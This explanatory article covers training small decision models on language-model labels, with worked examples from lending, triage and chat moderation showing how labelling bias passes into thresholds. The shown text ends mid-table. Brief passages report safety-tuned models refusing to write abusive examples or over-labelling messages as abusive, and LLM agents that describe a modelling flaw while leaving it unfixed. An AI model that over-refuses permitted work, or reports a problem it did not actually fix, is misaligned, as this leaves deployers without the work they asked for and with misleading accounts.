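# Training small decision models on labels from language models: inherited bias, auditing and accountability

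## What it means to train a small model on a language model's judgments

Organisations often have thousands of unsorted cases (loan files, patient complaints, chat messages) and no record of how a qualified person would have sorted them. They can have a large language model judge a sample of the cases, then train a much smaller model to reproduce its judgments. Researchers call this knowledge distillation, and they call the large model the "teacher" and the small one the "student". In plainer terms, the large model is the labelling model, whose judgments become the training data, and the student is the small model, which learns from those judgments and handles later cases.

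Plaid, an American company that links bank accounts to financial apps, works this way. *Universal Transaction Categorization* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how Plaid's engineers labelled cryptic bank entries that nobody had sorted into the categories they wanted. They defined about 130 kinds of income and spending, then gave a language model the definitions and each entry's description, date and amount, and had it choose one category per entry. They revised the instruction until the model agreed with human labellers more than 90% of the time on a held-out set. Then they ran it over about a million transactions and trained a small text model on the results. At 90% agreement, a person would have chosen a different category for about 100,000 of those training examples. Plaid handles data on hundreds of millions of transactions a day, and the categories are used in budgeting apps,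 fraud detection and credit decisions.

### Classifiers, scores and thresholds

A classifier is a program that puts a case into one of a fixed set of classes, such as urgent or not urgent. It uses features, which are measurable facts about the case, such as an applicant's monthly income or the words in a message. A label is the answer attached to a training case, and training means adjusting the classifier until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. Most classifiers produce a score between 0 and 1. The deployer, the organisation that uses the model to make or support decisions about people, chooses a decision threshold, and a score at or above it counts as a yes. *SafeChat*, Pereira's talk about chat moderation at the delivery company DoorDash, gives an example. A message whose "unsafe" score exceeds 0.5 goes to a language model for closer inspection, and the others go through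 with any swearing censored.

Small models come in several designs. Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ))

Here the x's are the features, the w's are their weights and b is a constant. With a few dozen features, anyone can read the weights and see what pushes a score up or down. A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no tests, such as whether income is above 2,000 or whether there was an overdraft this month, and a tree ensemble combines many trees. A random forest averages trees grown separately, while gradient boosting adds trees one at a time, fitting each to the errors that remain. Ensembles pick up combinations of features that logistic regression misses unless someone adds them as features. Small text encoders such as BERT and its compressed version DistilBERT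 convert raw text into numbers that represent words in context. They have tens or hundreds of millions of parameters, which is far fewer than a large language model has but still too many for a person to read.

The designs differ a good deal in speed. In *LLM on a Budget*, Luccioli, Iyengar and colleagues (2025) compared several at the US Federal Reserve Board, using labels from Google's Gemma 3. A gradient-boosted ensemble classified a batch of 32 texts in 0.08 milliseconds, while DistilBERT took 2.80. The researchers also describe the older designs as far more interpretable, because standard tools can show which words moved a decision. But they converted every text into 384 numbers before training these models, which weakens that advantage, because ranking those numbers by influence does not show which words mattered.

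### Hard labels, soft labels and invented cases

A hard label is a single verdict, while a soft label gives a probability for each possible verdict. Suppose a courier writes to a customer, "I know where you live, see you in five." A hard label has to be either "safe" or "threatening". A soft label might give "safe" a probability of 0.8 and "threatening" 0.2, so the small model can learn that the message is ambiguous.

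Some teams have the language model write the cases as well as label them. *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (Lu and Smith, 2025) describes the difference in terms of P(X), the distribution of texts that occur in reality, and P(Y|X), the distribution of correct labels given a text. A language model that labels real texts replaces only P(Y|X) with its own approximation. One that also writes the texts replaces both, which adds a second source of error. Labelling real cases is therefore the better choice in principle when they are plentiful.

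Real cases are not always available. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026) includes an experiment on triage, the sorting of arriving patients by urgency. Access to real emergency records is restricted, and they contain only terse notes, so the researchers had GPT-4 write complaints in the way patients talk, and reduced the original triage levels to urgent and non-urgent. They both trained and tested the models on synthetic complaints, so the experiment does not show how well the models would work with actual patients. For content moderation, Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026) report in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* that some language models refuse to write abusive examples and others write stereotyped ones. A synthetic dataset can therefore lack the messages that a moderator most needs to catch.

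### Reasons for the practice

The first reasons to train a small model on a language model's judgments are cost and speed. DoorDash's users exchange over 4 million chat messages a day, and a language model took 2 to 10 seconds per call, too slow for a conversation that may last six minutes. The company's small model had to answer in under 100 milliseconds nine times out of ten. According to Pereira, fewer than one message in ten now goes on to the language model, and the small model costs nothing per call beyond the servers that run it.

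By contrast, the deployer pays for labelling only once per training round, and the number of labels can be modest. Luccioli and colleagues had 125,179 public comments to sort by type of author. Their support vector machine, a small model, reached 90% accuracy with 875 labelled comments when an algorithm favoured those for which the model's predictions were least certain, and with 2,075 when they picked comments at random. However, their design treats the labels from the language model Gemma as correct, so "accuracy" here is best read as agreement with Gemma. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026), which trains small safety classifiers on a larger model's labels, avoids this by not using the larger model on the test data at all.

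The most recent public figures on savings come from recruitment. Popp, whose software screens job candidates by email, SMS and WhatsApp, had used OpenAI's models for every small decision in a conversation, such as whether the candidate wants to opt out, wants to talk to a person or is being abusive. *How Popp is saving 76% in token costs with Ellf and Jev* (Montani, 2026) reports that replacing those calls with Jev, a dedicated decision model, cut token costs by 76%, cut response time by a factor of more than seven and improved accuracy on every decision. Montani's company makes Ellf, so the account also promotes its own product.

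Popp did not train Jev on a language model's labels, but tuned its instructions and thresholds using 200 to 300 human-annotated messages for each task. The new system then ran silently alongside the old one on 25% of live messages, and people reviewed only the cases where the two disagreed. This method can show with little human review that the new system is no worse than the old one. However, nobody reviewed the messages that both systems got wrong in the same way, and a model trained to copy another is most likely to make errors of this kind.

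Another reason to train a small model is that some data is not allowed to leave the organisation that holds it. *Locally Deployable Small Language Models for Emergency Department Decision Support* (2026) points out that hospitals usually reach commercial models through cloud services, which means sending patient data outside. A small model can run on the hospital's own machines, but the model that labels its training data must either run locally too or label other data. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) took the second approach for UK police incident logs. The researchers' secure computing environment had one modest graphics card. They ran GPT-4o-mini on records from Boston to produce 10,000 training examples, then used these to adapt smaller Llama models that could run inside the secure environment. They did not have to send the British logs to OpenAI,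 but the models learned to identify vulnerability from American records.

Deployers also want stable behaviour. A vendor can update or retire a language model, whereas a small model stays the same until its owner retrains it. Meta's *Privacy Aware Infrastructure in the AI Native Era* (2026), on classifying data assets, recommends language models for ambiguous and new cases and moves settled behaviour into fixed rules for enforcement at scale. Retraining a small model, however, can change many of its predictions. On a set of political manifestos, Lu and Smith trained the same small model five times on labels from a 7-billion-parameter language model, and only 30% of its predictions stayed the same across all five runs, compared with 82% when it was trained on human labels. The gap may be narrower today, because their labelling models were small by current standards. Even so, a person refused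 by one version of such a small model might have been accepted by another.

Moving to a small model also does not always reduce accuracy. *RED-CT* (Farr, Manzonelli and colleagues, 2025) treated the language model as an imperfect annotator and added steps to limit the damage from its mistakes. The resulting small classifiers beat the language model's own labels in six of eight tests.

### Who does it

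Nobody seems to have measured how common this practice is. Lu and Smith call it increasingly popular in commercial, academic and policy work, and public accounts by companies support this for products where a single mistake does limited harm. Superhuman, which makes writing software, trains classifiers on labels from GPT and Gemini models to identify what kind of document a user is writing (Frazer, *Soft Labels, Hard Wins*). DoorDash's labels come from more than one source. Pereira describes training data that a free moderation service had first sorted, while InfoQ (2026) reports about 10 million messages from an earlier phase in which a language model had scored part of the traffic.

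Some large labelling operations don't train a model. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) reports that Pinterest has run language-model labelling daily for over a year to estimate how much violating content users see. Pinterest uses separate models to remove posts.

In lending, there is less evidence, and language models influence decisions less directly. *How we built LendScore* (Manning, 2025) describes Plaid's credit score, a gradient-boosted tree ensemble. Its training labels are real outcomes, recording whether a borrower fell 90 or more days behind within 12 months, across 1.44 million credit accounts. But its 145 features depend on machine judgment, because they are built largely from data in which Plaid's categorisation models have classified deposits as income or purchases as discretionary. *Agents in Action* (Chetlapalli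 and Vira, 2025) reports that Plaid's language-model annotator produces training labels for uses including credit, and that it agrees with people more than 95% of the time. A mistaken category can therefore affect a loan decision even though no language model judged the borrower. *Why two LLM agents beat one on financial classification* describes how Parafin, a small-business lender, uses language-model categories directly in live underwriting, without a small model in between. There is no publicly documented case of a lender training its approve-or-refuse model on a language model's verdicts.

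The published work on triage is research rather than reports of hospital use. It includes the experiment with complaints invented by GPT-4 and projects such as *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage* (2026), which adapted a 7-billion-parameter model to real emergency department records and so did not depend on a language model's opinion of who was urgent. None of this work shows a hospital sorting patients with a small model trained on such opinions. Hospitals and lenders have little reason to publicise their methods, so the lack of published examples is weak evidence that nobody does this.

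### The values inside a label

Many labels involve deciding what counts as risky, urgent or abusive, whereas calling a transaction "coffee" looks like a matter of fact. Plaid (2025) gives the example of a driver for two app-based services whose deposits the old system might have filed under "Other Income" and the new one files under "Gig Income". With the new label, a lender that regards gig work as unsteady can act on that view. Some labels in credit research are even more a matter of opinion. *Unleashing the power of text for credit default prediction* (2025) mentions earlier work that used ChatGPT to infer borrowers' personality traits from how they described their loans.

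Labels also reflect a judgment about which mistakes are worse. In the invented-complaints experiment, DistilBERT was right on 96% of cases but caught only 59% of the urgent ones, which is possible because urgent cases were rare. Logistic regression was right on 81% of cases and caught 87% of the urgent ones, but it raised many false alarms. A hospital worried about missing emergencies would choose logistic regression despite its lower accuracy. *From Triage to Discharge* (2026), a survey of language processing in emergency departments, finds that most triage studies ignore the order of the urgency levels, so giving a dying patient the lowest urgency counts as no worse an error than being one level off.

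In principle a deployer can set the balance between missed urgent patients and false alarms itself, by choosing the threshold. Let p be the probability that a patient is urgent, M the harm from missing an urgent patient and A the harm from a false alarm. Treating the patient as urgent does less expected harm when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × A, so the threshold for p is A / (A + M). If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold should be 0.1.

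A small model trained on a labelling model's verdicts estimates the probability that the labelling model would have called the patient urgent, rather than p. The score therefore includes any bias in those verdicts, and a single threshold for everyone cannot remove a bias that affects only some kinds of case. Kath and colleagues report that two instruction-tuned models, Flan-T5 and OPT-IML, labelled too few messages abusive, while GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2-Chat labelled too many, apparently because safety training had made them cautious. These tendencies held across several datasets and prompts. The models are old and newer ones may have different biases, but a team that chose among them on price would also have been choosing whether to miss more abuse or wrongly block more speech.

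Human labellers also bring their own values to the task. The same survey cites evidence that people with different psychological traits disagree systematically about which messages are harmful. A team of labellers contains some of that disagreement, and a manager can ask its members why they decided as they did. A single labelling model applies much the same leaning to a million cases, and the deployer may never have written down its own view to compare with the model's. For the people whose loans, places in the queue or messages are at stake, it therefore matters which of the labelling model's errors and preferences carry over into the small model, whether an auditor can find them there, and who is responsible for a decision based on judgments that nobody in the organisation made.

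## Deciding whether a language model should supply the label

A label can record an event, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan. It can also record an expert's judgment, such as the urgency level a nurse gave a patient, or whether something breaks a written policy, such as a platform's rule against threats. A language model can produce any of these labels from a short prompt, but its output means something different in each case.

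A loan verdict is a forecast, and a lender that grants the loan will eventually learn whether the forecast was right. A triage verdict imitates a nurse who knew more, because the nurse saw the patient and the model has only the notes. Close agreement with nurses shows that the model imitates them well, but the nurses may have been wrong about who was urgent. In moderation, the labelling model can work from the same message and the same rule as a human moderator, so its verdict comes closest to what the deployer wants. LinkedIn relies on this for its recommendation systems. Witteveen (2026) reports in *Companies are paying LLMs to generate text for decisions* that LinkedIn's engineers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a detailed product policy, then distilled it in two steps into a model less than a tenth of that size.

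*JevRisk* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested one system against two of these targets. The system uses code to compute standard warning signs from a customer's records, and the decision model Jev then estimates the customer's risk without any training labels. Performance was measured by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen good one, where 0.5 is chance. The AUC was 0.923 against a bank's own money-laundering ratings, but only 0.628 and 0.651 against actual repayment at two lenders. The bank data were synthetic and repayment was harder to predict for every method tested, so the kind of label explains only part of the gap. Even so, a high score for matching experts does not show how well a model predicts events.

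Expert verdicts can also be biased. *A Racially Unbiased, Machine Learning Approach to Prediction of Mortality* cites studies in which nonwhite patients received consistently lower urgency scores under the Emergency Severity Index, a scale that nurses use for triage. A labelling model that matched those nurses perfectly would reproduce the disparity.

### Outcomes that lenders never see

Plaid trained LendScore on repayment, which seems the ideal label for lending, but a lender finds out only whether the people it lent to repaid. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes this as the selective labels problem. The number of applicants without a repayment label can be very large. *Hidden Tails* (2026) reports that the American lender Lending Club issued 53,367 loans in 2012, compared with 337,277 applications it refused.

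Whether a lender can correct for the missing repayment outcomes of refused applicants depends on why it refused them. Let X be the application file, y the repayment outcome and a the lender's decision. If P(a | X, y) = P(a | X), the decision adds no information about repayment beyond what is in the file, and a model trained on granted loans can in principle extend to similar applicants who were refused. If loan officers also acted on something outside the file, such as an impression from a phone call, an accepted and a refused applicant with identical files may differ in how likely they are to repay. A language model given only the file cannot recover that information.

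*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) could measure the problem because the lender Monedo had approved 1,967 applications in Spain at random. Of those loans, 66% went bad, compared with 39% of the loans Monedo had granted in the usual way. Testing a model only on the usual loans gave an AUC that was off by about 0.12.

Lenders often try to estimate how refused applicants would have behaved, which is called "reject inference". A language model can read each refused file and estimate the outcome in seconds. *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines language-model guidance with reject inference for payment fraud, where blocking a payment also hides what would have happened. The results in *JevRisk* cannot justify using a language model for reject inference on loans, because Yang and colleagues tested it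 only on loans with a known outcome.

Older forms of reject inference have a modest record. *Reject Inference* (2025) describes a field divided between people who attribute any benefit to chance and people who expect moderate gains. Kozodoi and colleagues compared nine corrections on the Monedo data, and five ranked below ignoring the refused applicants. One of the five took its labels from a credit bureau's score, the nearest precedent for using an outside model. With those labels, the AUC stayed at 0.798 and the share of bad loans among those the model would accept rose from 23.9% to 25.1%. The best method, which reached an AUC of 0.817, set aside the refused applicants who were most unlike accepted ones and labelled only those of the rest for whom it made high-confidence predictions. A language model might do better than a bureau score, but a lender cannot tell without outcomes for some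 refused applicants.

Without those outcomes, agreement can be mistaken for proof that the decisions were right. In *AI-BAAM* (2025), a study of lending to small Malaysian businesses, a model trained on approved loans rated 97% of 264 refused applicants as high risk. The researchers concluded that the refusals had not been arbitrary. But nobody knows whether those businesses would have repaid, so the result shows only that the model and the lender agreed. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) examines a German bank that accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications and concludes, more generally, that the data do not identify the quantity that reject inference is supposed to correct.

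The direct remedy is to lend to some of the people the model would refuse. Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) found that approving 2–5% of these applicants was enough in their experiments to show how serious the problem was, at almost no cost. They also found that ordinary accuracy was highest when none of them were approved, so a lender that watches only accuracy will see no reason to try. These loans would be costly in a market like Monedo's, and a lender might keep them small.

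Observed outcomes are not neutral either, because a label of "defaulted" partly reflects how earlier scoring systems treated the borrower. In *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores*, Duarte and Fonseca (2026) studied a rule under which an extra credit inquiry lowers a person's score by five points on average without any change in the underlying credit report. Defaults over the next two years rose by 3.2 percentage points among people with earlier black marks, with no such effect among people with clean records.

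### Health cost in place of health need

The best-known case of a badly chosen target involved a commercial health algorithm and no language model. American health systems used the algorithm to find patients who needed extra help, but it predicted their future health costs. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. Because access to care was unequal, less money was spent on Black patients than on White patients with the same needs. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The cost predictions were accurate for each race, so an audit that checked only their accuracy would have missed the disparity.

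Better data would not necessarily have helped. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) proves that adding a feature can improve predictions of a stand-in label while making predictions of the true target worse. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed area. That person probably committed fewer offences per arrest, yet is more likely to be arrested again. A model trained on arrests will use the neighbourhood to raise that person's score, although their risk of offending is lower. In the simplest version of the result, a feature makes predictions of the true target worse if its correlations with the stand-in and the true target have opposite signs when the other features are held fixed.

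A language model's verdict is also a stand-in for the truth, so giving an extra feature to a small model trained on such verdicts can raise its agreement with the labelling model while making its decisions worse. Extra features would generally help if the verdicts differed from the truth only by independent random error.

A deployer can compare possible labels on a small sample before labelling the full dataset. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* compares active chronic conditions, avoidable costs and total costs as labels, using a sample of 1,024 patients from the health-cost data, balanced by race. The researchers report that a sample of this size, 3% of the data, was enough to identify the least biased label.

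### Asking a language model what to predict

Teams increasingly ask language models to plan the analysis as well. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) tested whether the models choose a suitable target to predict. They gave 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic prediction tasks in child welfare, healthcare and job training, each with a description of the data and ten example rows, and asked for modelling code. They used seven versions of the prompt, with different amounts of guidance, and repeated the requests to collect 9,240 responses. Another language model scored the code, and its scores closely matched an author's on the samples checked.

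Each task contained the same pitfall, which the study calls decision dependency. When a child-welfare hotline refers a family for investigation, the family may get services that prevent further harm. A model trained on all the records will rate similar families as low risk, and the hotline may then stop helping the families it helps most. The hotline needs the expected outcome without intervention, E[Y(0) | X], but a model trained on all the records estimates the expected outcome under past decisions, E[Y | X]. One accepted fix was to train only on cases that received no intervention.

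With no hint in the prompt, the six older models never avoided the trap in child welfare or healthcare, and avoided it in 20% of responses on job training. Five newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, avoided it in 23% of responses on child welfare, 2% on healthcare and 78% on job training. Zhang and Coston suspect that the job-training result is partly due to a famous dataset that may have been in the models' training data. When the prompt included a plain-language explanation of how interventions affect outcomes, the newer models produced suitable code in 1,345 of 1,350 responses.

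Reading a model's explanation was a poor substitute for checking its code. When the child-welfare prompt gave no hint, the newer models described the problem but did not fix it in 57% of responses, although most of those responses included a warning. This matters more because analysts may not overrule bad suggestions. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic experiment in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly instructed to favour.

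The study covers only one kind of mistake, and its healthcare task still used cost as the outcome. Its remedy, training only on people who received the relevant decision, is also of limited use to lenders, who already train only on people who received loans. This works only if the file explains past decisions and every kind of applicant was sometimes accepted. A strict cut-off breaks the second condition, and a better prompt can't fix that.

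### Alternatives to language-model labels

A few thousand real labels may make a language model's labels unnecessary. Yang and colleagues trained ordinary models on different numbers of past loans and compared them with JevRisk, which used none. These are the AUCs for logistic regression:

| Method | Home Credit | Lending Club |
|---|---:|---:|
| JevRisk, no labelled loans | 0.628 | 0.651 |
| Logistic regression, 300 loans | 0.587 | 0.594 |
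| Logistic regression, 1,000 loans | 0.640 | 0.629 |
| Logistic regression, 3,000 loans | 0.673 | 0.653 |

With 300 outcomes, a lender would have done better with Jev. With 3,000, logistic regression clearly beat Jev at Home Credit and matched it at Lending Club, where no model beat Jev until there were 10,000 outcomes. The pattern was similar for the bank's money-laundering ratings, which are expert judgments. The best conventional model matched Jev with 1,000 labels, only about 28 of them for high-risk customers. An expert spending two minutes on each case could label 1,000 cases in about 33 hours.

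Another option is to keep real labels as the target and use the language model's verdict as one feature. *LLM Classification Is Feature Engineering* (Pospisil, 2026) does this with logistic regression. A Gemini model judging whether tweets were ironic identified 96.5% of the ironic ones, but its verdicts had a Brier score (the average squared error of the stated probability) of 0.259, slightly worse than giving every tweet a probability of 0.5. The regression, fitted on human labels, converted a verdict of "ironic" to a probability of 0.69 and "not ironic" to 0.19. The deployer can then add other features and set a meaningful decision threshold.

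The language model's verdict needs to add new information. In *When Does a Classifier Help an LLM?*, Datta and Prahallad (2026) added Claude Sonnet 5's verdicts on credit-card customers to a random forest that already had the same data, and saw no gain. A language model that reads a loan applicant's written statement might add more, though they did not test this. Plaid's LendScore is a working example of the approach.

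Using the language model directly on every case suits small volumes, and it suits rules that change often because a new instruction takes effect at once. It also avoids any errors that training a small model would add. In Datta and Prahallad's test, Claude caught 47% of defaulters and the random forest caught 37%, but Claude also flagged more customers overall. The forest ranked customers better, with an AUC of 0.790 against 0.719, so lowering its threshold might have closed much of the gap in defaulters caught.

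Dedicated decision models make direct use cheaper. One such model, Jev, which TypeSafe AI released in September 2026, takes a description of a case and a set of questions, and returns choices or scores with probabilities instead of written text. According to Witteveen, it usually answers in 70 to 500 milliseconds and costs $0.042 per million input tokens. Yang and colleagues estimate that scoring all 307,511 Home Credit applicants would cost about $15. At that price, saving money is a weak reason to train a small model. Speed, keeping data in-house and fixed behaviour remain good reasons. Raschka (2026), in *Language Models for Text Classification*, expects a special-purpose classifier to match Jev on a narrow, well-defined problem.

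Jev also leaves the deployer dependent on judgments it cannot inspect. TypeSafe has disclosed little about how the model works, and its outputs can change between versions. One open alternative is Laya, but its developers report that its base versions score near chance on their own benchmark until fine-tuned. *JevRisk* does not test for bias between protected groups, although it multiplies each applicant's risk by a separate score for how risky their occupation is, which can act as a proxy for class or ethnicity. That score was 0.36 for one labourer and 0.05 for a state employee. Across the Home Credit sample, however, the occupation score raised the AUC only from 0.627 to 0.628, well within the margin of error.

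### A procedure for choosing

A deployer should first write one sentence stating what the label measures and which decision it assumes, such as "this applicant would repay if we granted the loan". If the deployer has recorded that outcome for a few thousand cases, it should train on those records and use a language model only for features. If the records leave out a whole group, it should collect outcomes for some of that group before any model guesses them. If no usable records exist, a language model can supply the labels once it has passed a test on a reference set of cases that qualified people labelled independently and that are kept out of training.

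A lender with 8,000 completed loans and 30,000 refusals has enough outcomes to train on. It can have a language model extract facts from applicants' written statements, and use those facts as features only if they improve predictions on loans held back for testing. It should not ask the language model to label the refusals. Granting small loans to a random 2% of the refused applicants would give it 600 real outcomes. A new lender with no completed loans could use Jev to rank applications for a human analyst, then replace it as repayments come in.

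The choice is harder for a hospital that wants to sort patients' written complaints by urgency. Past triage levels may reflect the nurses' bias, and later outcomes such as intensive care depend partly on how quickly staff treated the patient. The hospital could have several clinicians independently label about 1,000 real complaints, with names and race removed, and discuss the ones they disagree on. If the language model misses very few of the patients they label urgent, overall and in each patient group, it can label the rest. Otherwise the clinicians should label more complaints themselves.

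For a delivery platform with a rule against threats, a language model is the natural choice for labelling messages in bulk. Customer complaints would make poor labels, because some people report threats and others don't. Two moderators should first label a random sample using the written rule. Where they disagree, the platform needs to clarify the rule, perhaps with a draft from a language model, before it has a million messages labelled.

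## How the labelling model's errors pass into the small model

Training adjusts a small model so that its average penalty over the training labels is as low as possible. The usual penalty is log loss: −log s when the label is yes and −log(1 − s) when it is no, where s is the model's score. Take a set of cases that look identical to the small model because all their features match, and let q be the share of them that the labelling model approved. The average penalty for that set is

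−q log s − (1 − q) log(1 − s)

and it is lowest when s = q. With enough data and enough flexibility, the small model's score therefore becomes the probability that the labelling model approves a case with those features. The correct answers never enter the calculation. How much this matters depends on how q relates to p, the probability that the correct answer is yes.

### Random error

Suppose the labelling model gives the wrong verdict at the same rate, e, for every kind of case. A yes label can then arise in two ways. Either the correct answer is yes and the verdict is right, which has probability p(1 − e), or the correct answer is no and the verdict is wrong, which has probability (1 − p)e. Adding the two gives

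q = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p

With an error rate of 0.1, a true probability of 0.9 becomes a score of 0.82, and 0.2 becomes 0.26, while 0.5 stays the same. The errors move the scores towards 0.5 but keep them in the same order. As long as the error rate is below one half, a case scores above 0.5 exactly when its true probability is above 0.5, so a small model with a decision threshold of 0.5 makes the same decisions as one trained on correct labels. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) proves more generally that the best classifier stays the same under any errors that leave the most likely label for each kind of case unchanged.

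The small model can average out random labelling errors because correct labels for similar cases usually outnumber wrong ones. If five applicants have identical features and all deserve a yes, and each label has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that most of their labels are wrong is less than 1%. Near the threshold, the deployer needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels to get the same precision as with error-free labels, where e is the error rate. That is 1.6 times as many at an error rate of 10% and about 6 times as many at 30%.

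Label errors can change decisions made at thresholds other than 0.5. A hospital that mainly fears missing emergencies might use a threshold of 0.1. If the labelling model errs 10% of the time, even a patient who is certainly not urgent scores 0.1, so the hospital would mark everyone as urgent. To correct for this, the threshold on the small model's score should be 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18.

Errors can also be more common in one direction. A cautious labelling model might refuse many good applicants and approve few bad ones. *Learning with Noisy Labels*, by Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, analyses this case, in which the error rate depends only on the correct answer. The score is still a straight-line function of the true probability, as *Error-Bounded Correction of Noisy Labels* (2020) points out, so applicants stay in the right order. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification*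 (2021) concludes that the only difficulty is finding the right threshold. A small reference set would be enough to find it.

### Systematic error

These results assume that error rates do not depend on the small model's inputs, which is unlikely for a language model. Lu and Smith split the small model's total error into two parts. The first is the distance between the correct labels and the labelling model's labels, and the second is the distance between those labels and what the small model learned from them. More training data reduces only the second part. The split is approximate, but it fits their finding that small models trained on language-model labels stopped improving earlier than those trained on human labels.

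Whether an error counts as random depends on the small model's features. For example, a labelling model might consistently mark applicants down for spelling mistakes in their written statements. This error is systematic in the labelling model, but if the small model uses only income and debts, and spelling has no connection with either, the effect averages out across applicants. If the small model also uses the statements, it can learn the penalty. A deployer cannot detect systematic errors by running the labelling model twice and comparing the verdicts, because a consistent mistake appears in both runs.

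Errors that favour neither answer can still do harm if they are more frequent for one group. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) studies error rates that vary from case to case. If the rate does not depend on the correct answer and stays below one half, the formula above still holds for each case with its own e, and a threshold of 0.5 still gives the right decisions. Suppose the rate is 5% for group A and 30% for group B, perhaps because the labelling model reads B's dialect poorly. If the small model can see group, its scores run from 0.05 to 0.95 for A but only from 0.30 to 0.70 for B. A cautious lender with a threshold of 0.75 would refuse everyone in group B, including people certain to repay.

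### A loan example with two groups

Suppose half of a lender's applicants are in group A and half are in group B, and 60% of each group is creditworthy. The labelling model approves 90% of the creditworthy applicants in group A but only 80% of those in group B. In both groups, it refuses 90% of the applicants who are not creditworthy.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Creditworthy and approved | 54% | 48% |
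| Not creditworthy and approved | 4% | 4% |
| Total approved | 58% | 52% |
| Correct verdicts | 90% | 84% |
| False refusal rate | 10% | 20% |

The false refusal rate (the share of deserving applicants who are refused) is twice as high in group B, even though overall accuracy is 87%, which many teams would accept.

Now let the small model see which group each applicant belongs to, or a perfect stand-in for it, along with other features that reveal the true probability of repayment. Assume that the labelling model's error rates are the same at every level of that probability. The small model then learns

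q = 0.1 + 0.8p for group A

q = 0.1 + 0.7p for group B

At a threshold of 0.5, an applicant from group A needs a true repayment probability of 50% to get the loan, while one from group B needs about 57%. An applicant from group B with a 55% chance of repaying scores 0.485 and is refused, while one from group A with a 51% chance scores 0.508 and gets the loan. The scores rank applicants correctly within each group but not across the two groups.

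More labels make the small model more likely to learn the labelling model's bias. With 100 labelled applicants per group, chance moves the measured difference in approval rates by about 7 percentage points, so the small model may miss the 6-point difference or learn the reverse. With 10,000 per group, chance moves it by 0.7 points, and the small model will almost certainly learn the 6-point difference.

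A deployer also cannot tell from the labels whether the difference is an error. If only 52.5% of group B were creditworthy and the labelling model treated both groups alike, it would approve 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.525 = 52% of group B, the same share as before. *ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of bias with four numbers, the rates of wrong refusals and wrong approvals in each group. In one of its examples, 10% of the people in a poor neighbourhood who could repay a loan are refused because of bias. The paper suggests taking the four numbers from expert knowledge or from a small set of cases with both biased and unbiased labels, because learning them together with the classifier has no unique best answer. A deployer can take the unbiased labels from the reference set.

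### Hiding the group

Many lenders leave the protected trait out of the model. Suppose the lender removes group and every other feature except one: a neighbourhood flag that applies to 80% of group B and 20% of group A. Assume that within each group the flag has no connection with creditworthiness or with the labelling model's verdicts. Four in five flagged applicants then come from group B, so the small model's scores are

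with the flag: 0.8 × 0.52 + 0.2 × 0.58 = 0.532

without the flag: 0.2 × 0.52 + 0.8 × 0.58 = 0.568

The average score is 0.561 in group A and 0.539 in group B. The gap has shrunk from 6 percentage points to about 2.2 because the flag is an imperfect proxy for group. This shrinks the gap twice, first when the small model learns from a mixed neighbourhood and again when it scores people from both groups who live there. Each step multiplies the gap by 0.6, the difference between 80% and 20%.

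But the lender has to make decisions. Suppose it has money for only half of its applicants and sets the threshold at 0.55, between the two scores. Everyone without the flag gets a loan and everyone with it is refused, so the lender approves 80% of group A and 20% of group B. The labelling model's 6-point gap has become a 60-point gap, and the false refusal rate is now 20% in group A and 80% in group B. The lender gains nothing from this, because 60% of the applicants in either kind of neighbourhood are creditworthy and drawing lots would have found as many good borrowers.

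This is an extreme case, because a model with one yes-or-no feature can produce only two scores. A threshold of 0.53 would have approved everyone and left no gap. With more features, the scores spread out, and the flag changes the decision only for people near the threshold. Suppose the small model also has a feature that gives each applicant's true probability of repayment, and that these probabilities are spread evenly between 20% and 100% in both groups. The table compares four versions of the small model, which all use a threshold of 0.55 and approve about half of the applicants.

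| Features | Gap in average score (points) | Gap in approval rate (points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Group only | 6.0 | 100 |
| Flag only | 2.2 | 60 |
| Group and repayment probability | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| Flag and repayment probability | 2.2 | 3.6 |

Good features greatly reduce the harm, and hiding the group reduces it further. But in the third row, the gap in approvals is still larger than the 6-point gap in the labelling model's own verdicts. The labelling model's errors are spread over creditworthy applicants of every kind, but the small model's threshold concentrates their effect on people in the middle of the range, where there are many applicants and a slightly lower score changes the result. An auditor who compares only average scores would miss this, so the deployer has to compare the groups' approvals and false refusal rates at the threshold it will use.

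### Limited and flexible small models

So far the small model could learn the labelling model's approval rate for every combination of features. Logistic regression usually cannot, because it misses combinations of features. Suppose the labelling model approves 60% of applicants except those who are both young and from a flagged neighbourhood, of whom it approves 40%. If the four combinations are equally common, a logistic regression with one weight for age and one for neighbourhood learns roughly these rates:

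| Applicant | Labelling model | Logistic regression |
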